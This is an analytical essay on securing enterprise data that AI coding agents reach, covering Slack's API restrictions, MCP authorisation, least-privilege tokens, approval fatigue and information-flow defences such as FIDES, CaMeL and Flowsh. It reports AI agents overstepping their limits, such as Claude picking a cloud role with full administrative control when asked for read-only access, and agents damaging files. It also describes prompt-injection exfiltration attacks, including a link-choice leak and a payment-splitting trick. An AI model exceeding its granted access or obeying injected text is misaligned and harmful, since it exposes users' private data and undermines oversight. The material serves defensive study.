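Besides offering live search, Slack restricted the copying of its data in May 2025. Its earlier API terms (Slack, 2022) barred developers from using its programming interfaces to replicate or compete with Slack, but didn't ban bulk export or lasting copies. The new terms applied to new apps from 29 May and to existing ones from 30 June. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) refers only to stronger safeguards on how outside apps store, use and share data. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) lists bans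 on bulk export, on lasting copies or indexes, and on using the data in large language models. The last ban probably doesn't cover every use in a language model, because Slack's search guide recommends giving results to one and bans using them for training.

Slack also slowed the two methods that apps use to read channels and threads. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limits new apps sold outside the Marketplace to one request a minute, with up to 15 messages per request. A customer's own internal app gets at least 50 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 messages each. At those rates, the outside app needs about 46 days to copy a million messages, and the internal app needs 20 minutes. An earlier version of the notice would have extended the limit to existing installations, first from September 2025 and then from March 2026, but the current version exempts them.

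Independent firms had to plan around those deadlines. Dust, which sells AI agents to companies, stopped importing Slack messages for new customers. In July 2025, it warned existing customers not to reinstall its Slack app because a new installation would get the lower limit.

*Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports that Glean told customers the change was "hampering your ability to use your data". On 3 March 2026, Glean stopped using the Slack interfaces that had fed its index. Glean's *Upgrade to Slack RTS* describes the replacement, which still copies lists of users, channels and memberships but fetches message text live. Each employee must authorise the connection, and until then sees little beyond public channels. Customers lost the daily digest, and messages that arrive in a channel by email no longer appear in results. Glean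 can add its own ranking to the results of Slack's search, but it can't recover messages that the search missed.

Customers with an exception from Slack can keep a full index, according to Glean's *Slack hybrid connector best practices*. Such an exception might explain why Unblocked can take in messages continuously even though Workato says that Slack permits only live search. The hourly and three-day refresh intervals in Glean's documentation still matter for customers with an exception. For everyone else, Slack now determines who may read a message when the query is made. Glean opposed the change, but it makes Glean's customers safer in this respect.

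Slack cited privacy, arguing that bulk downloads could expose sensitive conversations and undermine controls such as private channel membership. Critics saw a commercial reason, because Slack's owner, Salesforce, sells its own AI agents. Morgan's *Salesforce Rivals Blocked From Using Slack Data* says the change "feels like a competitive move", and National Law Review reports that many in the industry thought the same.

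Slowing down unreviewed apps is a reasonable response to a real privacy problem. The ban on lasting copies is harder to justify on privacy grounds alone, because it also covers apps that Slack has reviewed and customers have chosen. Slack grants exceptions, and it lets a customer's internal app copy messages at full speed, although an index built in-house can also have an outdated member list. A narrower rule could have let reviewed firms keep an index if they checked membership with Slack on every query. This would have dealt with stale permissions, but not with the risk of someone stealing the copy.

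Slack also gains from the arrangement. Search by meaning requires a plan with Slack AI Search, so a rival's product works better on Slack data once the customer has bought that plan. The timing was also awkward for rivals, because the limits on new installations began immediately, while the live search interface was still in a closed test. Slack announced the interface's release in February 2026. Even if Slack acted because of privacy, commercial interest is probably part of the reason the ban is so broad.

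The episode shows a drawback for customers of leaving data with its owner, who also controls the terms of access. National Law Review notes that Salesforce can change those terms by giving notice, unless a customer has negotiated otherwise. Its warning that companies must redesign their internal language models looks too broad, because Slack (2025) clarified in October that the rules on its search interfaces apply only to third parties.

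### When the owners import other firms' data

Atlassian owns the systems that hold Jira tickets and Confluence pages, but for GitHub code and Google Drive files it is a third party, like Unblocked. Some of its connectors index such sources in depth, and others retrieve from them live for customers who don't want a stored copy. Code Context indexes GitHub repositories. Atlassian promises, as every indexer does, that users and agents will retrieve only code they already have access to, and the same questions about refresh times apply.

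Atlassian lets an administrator turn on the GitHub and Google Drive connectors once for everybody, so users don't have to sign in separately. But Atlassian then has to work out what each person may see, whereas a live query with the user's own token would leave that to GitHub. Atlassian also lets agents add relationships they discover to the graph. If an agent learns from a restricted page that two projects are connected, somebody has to decide who may see that connection, just as with the summaries stored in an index.

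Even without an index, data moves between systems. Jira's Slack app can turn a thread into a ticket and keep adding the conversation as comments, according to Atlassian. People who can open the ticket may then be able to read messages that only channel members could read before. Similarly, an agent in Slack Code posts changes from a repository into a channel, where Slack's permissions determine who can read them, not GitHub's. Copilot in Slack can use only the GitHub material it is permitted to use (GitHub, 2026), but that limit doesn't ensure that everyone in the channel is allowed to see its answer.

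### The cost of asking each system separately

Every connection takes up part of the context window before the agent makes a request, because the agent needs a description of each tool. GitHub (2026) shortened its MCP server's tool list by around 23,000 tokens, or 50%, which implies that the old list took up about 46,000. Teams can load fewer tools, and GitHub now hides those that an access token doesn't permit, but an agent with five or six such servers still needs room in its context window for tool descriptions from each one.

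Separate searches can also miss links. In the refund case, the agent has to get from the ticket to the change that disabled the check, then to the incident thread, and then to the payment design. It can do this with live queries if each item mentions the next, for instance by ticket number. But each step takes another call, and the results usually stay in the context window even if they were only needed to find the next item. If the agent follows each of the three links successfully 90% of the time, it reaches the payment design about 73% of the time. If the engineers in the thread never mentioned the ticket or the change, the agent has to guess the words they used.

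Atlassian itself makes this argument, contrasting its graph with agents that fetch raw data one tool at a time. It reports 44% better answers with 48% fewer tokens in internal benchmarks. Elsewhere it says only that the comparison was with agents that lacked the graph's context, so the figures don't show how a well-configured set of live connections would have performed.

Glean's arrangement with Slack is a compromise between the two designs. Glean stores memberships and signals about how people use Slack, which help with ranking, and leaves the message text in Slack. This probably works well when the developer remembers roughly what the thread was about. It works less well when the agent doesn't know there was an outage, because Glean can't rank a thread that Slack's search didn't return.

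## The case for giving agents narrower rights than their users

With both a shared index and a live query, the agent may see whatever the developer may see. Many engineers who design sign-in systems think this rule is wrong, however well a vendor enforces it. A company might give a senior engineer access to 200 repositories because nobody can predict which ones the job will require, and because it trusts the engineer not to browse the payroll code. An agent that uses the engineer's token gets access to the same 200 repositories without the judgement that justified it. These engineers would instead give the agent its own identity and only the rights its current task requires.

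Saltzer and Schroeder made this idea, called least privilege, one of their design principles in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in the wording on the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. Saltzer's 1974 version, which Seamons quotes in university slides, covered every program but only privileged users. Permission mirroring departs from both versions because it bases a program's rights on who is asking, not on what the job needs.

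Saltzer and Schroeder also define a principal, the entity to which a system grants authorisations, as "the unit of accountability". An agent that uses a developer's token shares that developer's identity, so nobody can hold the two to account separately. GitHub's audit log already has this problem because it shows only the developer's name.

### What goes wrong with borrowed credentials

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, explains why a borrowed credential is riskier in an agent's hands than in a developer's. Agents are open to prompt injection through the text they read. They start other programs that their own safeguards don't observe, and they act too fast for anyone to check each step. Ganesan, an independent researcher, reviewed five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and found four classes of failure:

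- Credentials sit where the agent, the programs it starts and other software on the machine can read them, and anybody who copies one can use it from anywhere.
- Safeguards run inside the agent, so text that subverts the agent can also switch off its safeguards.
- Credentials allow far more than the task needs, for far longer.
- Services can't tell an agent's actions from its user's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it.

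Narrower rights address the third class, and a separate identity for the agent addresses the fourth. Preventing the other two depends on where a company keeps its keys and runs its controls. A narrow token in a readable file is still easy to steal, though the thief gets less access. Ganesan chose the incidents to illustrate different failures, so they show that each kind happens but not how often.

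The US National Security Agency reached similar conclusions in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026). The agency warns that many MCP servers don't authenticate anyone, and that those that do often fail to separate the right to read from the right to change or delete. It also criticises the protocol for having no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, and no rules for refreshing or revoking tokens. A server a user has already approved can gain new abilities without further approval.

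Of the NSA's examples, GitHub's MCP server is the closest to a context layer. The agency writes that users give the server blanket access to act for them, and that it may then read private repositories and write to public ones. This setup is common, but the product doesn't require it, since GitHub also offers a read-only mode and tokens for selected repositories. But a developer in a hurry may well choose the broad token because it works for every task.

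The NSA recommends least privilege for the processes that run MCP. The operating system should deny each server access to files and internal networks it doesn't need. The NSA also recommends separating tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, filtering outgoing traffic, and logging each tool call with its parameters and the identities involved.

### How to narrow a token

The simplest step is to limit what a token covers. A fine-grained token might let an agent read and write one repository, or read tickets in one project without editing them. A read-only token prevents damage to the source system, but it doesn't protect secrets that the agent can read.

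A short token lifetime limits the harm from theft. If a thief copies a token at a random moment, a one-hour token works for another half an hour on average and a 90-day token for another 45 days. But many clients also hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without asking the user again. If a company sets one-hour access tokens but lets refresh tokens last for months, it has limited the harm only from theft of the access tokens.

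A token can also be valid for only one server. If a developer connects the agent to an MCP server with a dishonest owner, the owner receives a token each time the agent calls but can't use it on Slack, because Slack accepts only tokens meant for Slack. This doesn't help if somebody steals the Slack token itself. To prevent a thief from using it, the issuer can tie the token to a cryptographic key that stays with the client. Ganesan notes that MCP by default uses ordinary bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

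Engineers use OAuth token exchange to record both the user and the agent. The agent's software sends a token to an authorisation server, which issues a new one that can name both a subject (the person the agent works for) and an actor (the agent itself). A log could then show that a developer's coding agent read a private thread, instead of naming only the developer.

The authorisation server can also use the exchange to reduce the agent's rights. The new token should cover only things that meet three conditions: the user may access them, the company allows any coding agent to access them, and the task needs them. Suppose a developer can read 200 repositories, the company keeps agents out of 50 of them, and the task needs one of the rest. The agent then gets access to only that one. A token that names both the user and the agent can still cover all 200 repositories unless the server narrows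 it.

Ganesan's own design goes further. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, where the model can't reach them. The developer uses a passkey, a sign-in confirmed with a fingerprint or PIN on a phone or laptop, to sign a mandate listing the services and actions the agent may use and when the permission ends. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second mandate must stay within the limits of the first. For risky actions, the authenticator sends a summary to the developer's device, and the approval covers only that action. Ganesan hasn't built a full version, so the claim that it would have blocked or contained all five incidents is a judgement based on the design. Ganesan also acknowledges that people may tire of the approvals.

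### The current MCP rules

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, is the latest version of the protocol's authorisation rules. Authorisation remains optional, as it was in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the version that the NSA cites. Servers that use authorisation over the network should follow rules based on OAuth. Servers on the developer's own machine, which communicate with the agent directly, should instead take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the computer passes to a program when it starts.

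When an MCP server is accessed over a network, a client requesting a token must specify which server it is for, and the server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. The server also may not pass the tokens it accepts on to another service, so a context layer that offers an MCP server and uses it to query Jira needs a separate credential for Jira.

The rules on how much a token may cover are less strict. A client should request only the scopes it needs, and the server should specify them when it refuses the first request. If the server specifies none, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. That list is meant to contain only the basic scopes, but a careless operator could list every scope, and clients following the rules would then request them all.

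An agent that needs more access during a task goes through a step-up. The server refuses the request and names the missing scopes. The client asks the authorisation server for a new token that combines the old scopes with the new ones, then tries again. It keeps the old scopes because an agent that gains the right to edit tickets still needs to read them. But nothing in the procedure removes a scope when a task ends. Suppose an agent starts the week with two scopes and adds a different one for each of five tasks. It finishes with seven, although no task needed more than three. A company can avoid this by starting each task with a fresh authorisation, though this means more requests.

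The July version also addresses part of the NSA's criticism. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of protocol-level sessions, which the agency had feared an attacker could hijack. Clients must now keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate, and check which server sent a response if the response names one. These rules matter because a single deployment can cross several systems and organisations, as Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) points out. They help get each credential to the right place, but a correctly delivered token can still have far too broad a scope.

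### Letting the identity provider approve connections

Under the standard rules, every employee connects every MCP server separately. An optional extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that employees sign in through, such as Okta. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the sequence:

1. The developer signs in to the coding agent with a company account, and the agent's software keeps the proof of identity.
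2. The software asks the identity provider for permission to connect to a particular MCP server. The provider checks the administrator's policy, for instance whether the developer is in the right group, and either refuses or issues a signed grant.
3. The software takes the grant to the MCP server's own authorisation server, which verifies it and issues an access token.
4. The agent calls the MCP server with that token. The developer never sees a consent screen for the server.

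This lets a security team see and change all connections in one place, and it prevents developers from accidentally linking personal accounts to work tools. When somebody leaves, an administrator can cut off their access centrally, with immediate effect according to the project. A buyer should test this with an access token already in use, because calls with an existing token go to the MCP server and not back to the identity provider.

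The extension doesn't necessarily give an agent less access than its user, though. The Model Context Protocol project announced in June 2026 that users would get servers "scoped to the groups and roles they already have". Administrators control access centrally, but an agent still mirrors its user's permissions unless they write a stricter policy for agents. The lack of a consent screen could even make access broader, because a developer who would have declined to let the agent search private channels no longer gets to choose. The administrator has to make that choice for everyone.

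Adoption is also incomplete. The extension's Model Context Protocol interest group acknowledges that the identity provider, the agent and the MCP server's authorisation server must all support it. In June, Okta was the first supported identity provider, and the clients included Claude Code and VS Code. The servers included Atlassian and Linear, and Slack was working on support, but GitHub wasn't listed. Atlassian describes its support as a private beta, in which it checks the grant but still issues its own scoped tokens.

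A separate extension lets a program sign in with no user present, which would suit an agent that runs overnight. An agent that signs in this way has its own identity, but no user's permissions can limit what it may do, so somebody has to define its rights from scratch. The Model Context Protocol overview notes that neither extension is active by default.

### The refund bug with a narrow token

In the refund case, a developer who can read 200 repositories asks an agent to fix one bug. The comparison below is between a token for all 200 repositories and one limited to the refund service's repository and the bug's ticket. It assumes the ticket system can limit a token to a single ticket, which a company would have to check.

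| | 200 repositories, read and write | One repository and one ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Code the agent can read or change | All 200 repositories | The refund service |
| If a hostile customer's text steers the agent | Code from any repository could leave the company | Refund code and the ticket could leave the company |
| If somebody steals the token | All 200 repositories until it expires | The refund service and the ticket until it expires |
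| What the fix needs and the token doesn't cover | The ticket, the private Slack thread and the payment design | The private Slack thread and the payment design |

Token lifetime makes the difference larger. A 90-day token for 200 repositories exposes 432,000 repository-hours, while a two-hour token for one repository exposes two. The ratio exaggerates the benefit, because repositories aren't equally valuable and the one the narrow token covers, whose code moves customers' money, is probably among the most sensitive. With the narrow token, the agent still has access to the customer's complaint, the refund code and a way to post a comment that the customer might receive, so an attack that needs only those would still work.

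The larger difficulty is that the fix depends on information nobody knew the agent would need. The agent finds the disabled check in the repository but can't read the Slack thread that explains it. If no note in the code mentions the outage, the agent has no reason to ask for more access. It then wrongly switches the check back on, partly because of its narrow token.

If a note does mention the outage, the agent can request access to Slack. But Slack's scopes apply to types of conversation, so the narrowest suitable request covers every private channel the developer belongs to. The developer approves it, and the agent finds the thread, then requests access to the payment design in Confluence. The agent gets the right answer, but it has interrupted the developer twice and gained access to much more of Slack than it needed.

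A context layer could search with the developer's full rights but tell the agent only that a restricted item matches. The agent could then request access to that specific item, which would make the request easier to judge. The developer is already allowed to read the item, so the hint reveals little. However, the layer itself would need broad access, even though the agent wouldn't have it.

None of these arrangements stops the agent from repeating the thread in its pull request. Narrower reading rights don't limit where the agent can share information that it must read for its task.

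### What MCP servers use in practice

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, October 2025), which Ganesan cites, analyzes 5,205 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 88% need credentials, 53% depend on static keys (API keys or personal access tokens) and 8.5% use OAuth. A static key is a long-lived password for software that typically works until somebody replaces it. The figures come from Astrix, a security company with an interest in the result because it sells protection for such credentials. It released its own tool for MCP secrets alongside the study.

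The numbers are plausible, but they need careful reading. If all three are shares of the whole sample, about 4,580 servers need credentials, 2,760 use static keys and 440 use OAuth, which leaves roughly 1,380 that use some other kind of credential. Skverer and Ganesan don't explain in their summaries what those are. The study also counts projects without weighting them by use, so an abandoned hobby project counts as much as GitHub's official server. The figures are more than a year old and predate the July 2026 rules.

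Careless developers are only partly to blame for exposed credentials. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth, so users have to supply a long-lived key. Astrix also found that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables, which it presents as poor practice. Yet under the MCP specification, local servers should take credentials from the environment. A server can therefore follow the specification and still leave a broad, long-lived key where other programs may read it.

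Developers also differ in how they control their agents. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 53% restrict what their agents can access, and 20% log or audit what the agents do. The researchers recruited volunteers and discarded most of the 583 responses as incomplete, rushed or suspicious, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

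### The cost of narrow rights

Critics of least privilege for agents complain that somebody has to set the limits and that the limits get in the way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous actions, safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer says permission requests defeat the point of being faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

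Limits can also reduce interruptions if the agent is free to act within them. A developer who knows that an agent can access only one repository has less reason to watch it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered, 81% were more willing to grant a request when its scope was clearly bounded, and 82% when the agent worked in a controlled environment. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

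Developers' sense of which requests are safe is a poor guide to the risks of a context layer. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more comfortable granting read-only access, which makes sense if the worry is that an agent will delete files. With private channels and restricted documents, however, the harm often begins with reading, so a request to search all private channels may look safer than it is.

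Setting rules in advance could reduce the interruptions, but people seem reluctant to commit to them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote rules to allow, forbid or require approval for kinds of action such as spending money or reading private information.

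The rule-writers did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions. That was 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action and 14.5 points less than the group with a model as reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, a person had approved 133. Developers might write firmer rules than these participants did, but step-up requests may have the same problem, because they also put off the decision until the agent is in the middle of a task.

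### Whether people read what they approve

Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, and valued it as an opportunity for human judgement. An approval request is a modern prescript, and it is useful only if people exercise that judgement.

Many users say they don't review agents' permission requests carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the types of action, the rate was highest (36%) for access to the internet, outside interfaces and connected tools, which would include calls to a context layer. It was lowest (21%) for reading secrets and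 other sensitive files.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

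Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for a product change, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove much by itself, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. In a more informative experiment, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

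The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a developer at work, so the true rate may be higher. The participants in Yan's experiment who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of the excessive ones. One likely reason for the gap is that seven of their 18 requests were excessive, while Anthropic's testers saw a single bad request among many good ones. People stop checking requests when they almost never find a bad one. If that's right, people will check an agent's requests more carefully when it makes fewer unnecessary ones.

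Requests can also be impossible for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who approves a routine-looking setup script, for example, also approves whatever code is inside it. Scope requests have a similar weakness, since "read private channels" doesn't tell the developer which conversations the agent will open.

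*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests designs that tie each approval to a specific effect. In tests with simulated users, the agents finished all 97 harmless tasks and made an average of 0.75 approval requests per task, so agents can ask for specific approvals without asking constantly. But an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time unless a rule also limited the total, because no single piece was large enough to trigger a request. The tests can't show how carefully real people would read the requests.

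Anthropic has responded by having a model do most of the reviewing. Its auto mode sends each action to a classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The classifier stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026, so it had reason to present the comparison favourably, but the gap is too large for favourable presentation alone to explain.

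An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode's classifier blocked it. A token without the right to grant administrator roles would also have blocked it, without relying on a classifier that missed about one dangerous command in nine. But someone would have had to think of that limit before the task began.

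## The case for controlling where data may flow

In the refund case, the agent has good reasons to read the private thread and to comment on the ticket. The harm comes from putting the thread into the comment, which access-control lists don't cover.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Text from an attacker can then get the agent to collect the data and send it out. Willison knows of no reliable way to stop models from following instructions in what they read, so he advises people to remove one of the three. A filter that catches 95% of attacks isn't enough, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the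 chance that at least one of 50 succeeded would be about 92%.

A coding agent with a context layer has all three almost by definition. The layer exists to give the agent private data, and untrusted text is hard to keep out when customers' complaints become tickets. Willison generally finds the agent's means of sending data out the easiest of the three to remove, but a coding agent delivers its work through pull requests, which can also carry data out.

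Anthropic limits where Claude's web tool can send data rather than blocking its web access. The tool may open only addresses that the user typed or a web search returned. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so a hostile page can't override it by manipulating the model. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and the rule didn't stop the agent from revealing data through its choice of links. Willison reported in July 2026 that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had obtained a user's name, home city and employer through this gap, which Anthropic has since closed.

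### Labels in the refund case

Information-flow control gives each item of data a label. When the agent combines items, software combines their labels, and a rule outside the model checks the result before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that record who may read an item and whether its source is trusted. Suppose three engineers, A, B and C, have some access to the material on the refund bug.

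| Item | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Private Slack thread | A, B, C | Yes |
| Payment design in Confluence | A, B | Yes |
| Ticket with the customer's complaint | All staff | No |
| Summary of all three | A, B | No |

Only people who may read every source may read the summary. A shared index needs the same strict rule for its stored summaries. The summary is also untrusted, because one of its sources is untrusted.

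The software then applies two rules to the agent's actions. Under the reader rule, data may go to recipients R only if they are all among its permitted readers S (R ⊆ S). Under the trust rule, the agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. Posting the summary on the ticket would break the reader rule because it would send the summary to the customer, who isn't in {A, B}. It would also break the trust rule because the customer's untrusted text helped to produce the summary. The software therefore blocks the comment, however persuasive the complaint was.

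Some systems require an outgoing message to satisfy only one of the two rules. Their designers reason that if no untrusted text influenced the agent, the user probably meant to send the data. This approach stops attackers but not careless sharing. If the ticket had come from a colleague and contained no outside text, the agent could have put the private thread into a pull request that every engineer could read. A company that wants to protect the channel's members needs to enforce the reader rule whether or not the other rule is satisfied, even though this will block more legitimate work.

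It would block the bug fix, for example. The agent wrote the new code after reading the thread and the design, so the code has the label {A, B}, but every engineer at the company can read the repository. Somebody has to declassify the code, which means deciding to release it to more people. It seems reasonable to ask A to do this, since A can read the sources and check that the pull request doesn't repeat them.

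### CaMeL plans before it reads

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder, using an address from a recent email:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: get the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
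2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address.
3. The software running the program tags the address with its source and permitted readers.
4. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the tags. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the software can ask the user.

The tags fix a weakness in a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, a hostile email could still supply the wrong address, even though it couldn't change the plan. Willison acknowledges that he likes CaMeL partly because it builds on his proposal.

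The design also helps with privacy, because the company that runs the planning model never sees the email. A smaller model on the user's own computer could read it.

The DeepMind team reported that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. But the team said prompt injection wasn't fully solved, because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions. The quarantined model can still be wrong. A hostile complaint couldn't make CaMeL run a different plan, but it could introduce a false account of the bug into the existing one.

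*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that Python's flexibility makes CaMeL's plans hard to check in advance. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, show a way to do so for the restricted Python that CaMeL accepts. Their software maps the orders in which a plan's steps could happen and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as a ban on sending money to a recipient taken from untrusted text. If it finds one, it sends the failing sequence back to the planning model, which tries again before any tool has run. The map simplifies loops, so the check rejects some safe plans. Rules about who may read a particular document can be checked only when the plan runs.

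### FIDES hides what would restrict the agent

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets an agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns data that would make the agent's current label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can then pass the variable to another tool without reading the data, have an isolated model answer a question about the data, or read the data itself and accept the stricter label.

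The isolated model's answer can be limited to yes or no. An agent working on the refund bug could ask whether the complaint describes a duplicate payment, and the customer's text could then affect the plan by at most one bit. A policy can treat such an answer as safe enough to act on.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules on. That count excludes cases that the team thought the benchmark had misjudged. An ordinary agent with the same rules also stopped every attack, so the rules provide the security. The variables are meant to recover some of the tasks that the rules prevent the agent from completing. The figures below show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

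| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules on | FIDES, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The rules lowered the score by 42 points, and FIDES recovered only about eight of them. With o1, a stronger model from OpenAI, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew to 16 points. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably handle the variables better. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from defences such as FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

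The perfect security score also depended on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted. A company can't do that because it doesn't know where the next attack will be. The test shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right.

Even then, the guarantee covers only data that the agent copies or rewrites into an action, not what an observer can infer from the choice of action. If the agent closes the ticket only when the private thread confirms an outage, a customer who sees the ticket close learns something about the thread. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing such inferences would rule out almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

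*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) replies that attackers can make such leaks efficient, and proves a stronger guarantee for agents written in its own formal language. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES's tracking on influence of this kind, and it caught 17 of 40 cases. The paper's own tracker caught 37, but the same team designed both the tracker and the test. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests a more practical standard for agents that plan first, which is to allow only the disclosures that the user's plan calls for.

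### The 2026 successors

Kolluri and colleagues, also largely at Microsoft, extended FIDES with Prudentia, an agent that takes the labels and rules into account when it plans. They argue that earlier tests should have compared how much agents can do without asking a person, because an ordinary agent in a company asks before each consequential action. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without asking, FIDES 50% and an ordinary agent 24%.

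Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which it then treats as trusted. If a harmless email contains ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals or endorsements across the benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%).

One mistaken endorsement can leave private data unprotected, because Prudentia lets data go out if either the reader rule or the trust rule permits it. A developer who endorsed the customer's complaint without noticing a hidden instruction would also remove the protection for the private thread. Kolluri and colleagues don't offer a similar shortcut for releasing secrets, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

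The most relevant successor for engineers is *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which applies flow control to the command line that coding agents use. A command's text doesn't reliably show what it will do, since it may start a script that starts other programs. Flowsh therefore runs each command in isolation and records the files it opens and the servers it contacts. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the rules allow. It checks web requests before they leave, because they can't be undone. Labels stay with the files, so an agent can't save a secret and later send it out as unlabelled data.

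Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and engineering tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They compared it with an agent that could take any action but asked for approval before each one that might be unsafe. On the office and engineering tasks, Flowsh cut approvals from 6.7 to 1.2 per completed task, but the completion rate fell from 96% to 88%. On Terminal-Bench, approvals fell from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed task and the completion rate from 78% to 68%. Flowsh also took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens.

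In the security test, the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the agent had read a planted instruction. With nobody available to approve anything, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks, while all 51 attacks succeeded against the unrestricted agent. Because this result doesn't depend on the model resisting manipulation, it is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate against one particular model.

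The approval figures assume an ideal reviewer who rejects every attack and approves everything else. Anthropic's paid testers, however, let most dangerous commands through. Flowsh may help because its first request concerned the attack itself in 39 of 45 attack runs, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested this with real people.

Today's coding agents rely mainly on approvals and sandboxes, according to Kim and colleagues, but some commercial products already enforce simple flow rules. GitHub's lockdown mode, which hides text written by people who can't change the code, works like a trust label. Slack's search applies a reader rule by using only public material to answer questions in public channels. Each covers a single product, so neither can track a Slack message into a GitHub pull request. Microsoft has published code for FIDES, which a company could use to try rules that cover several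 systems.

### Where the labels come from

Flow control needs a correct label on every item. Costa and colleagues assume that labels exist or that software can infer them, for instance by treating an email's sender and recipients as its readers. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes taking labels from the source system's access-control lists. A context layer could readily do this because it already checks permissions against those lists. It would have to send the list of readers with each passage, and if the list was copied an hour ago, the label would be an hour out of date.

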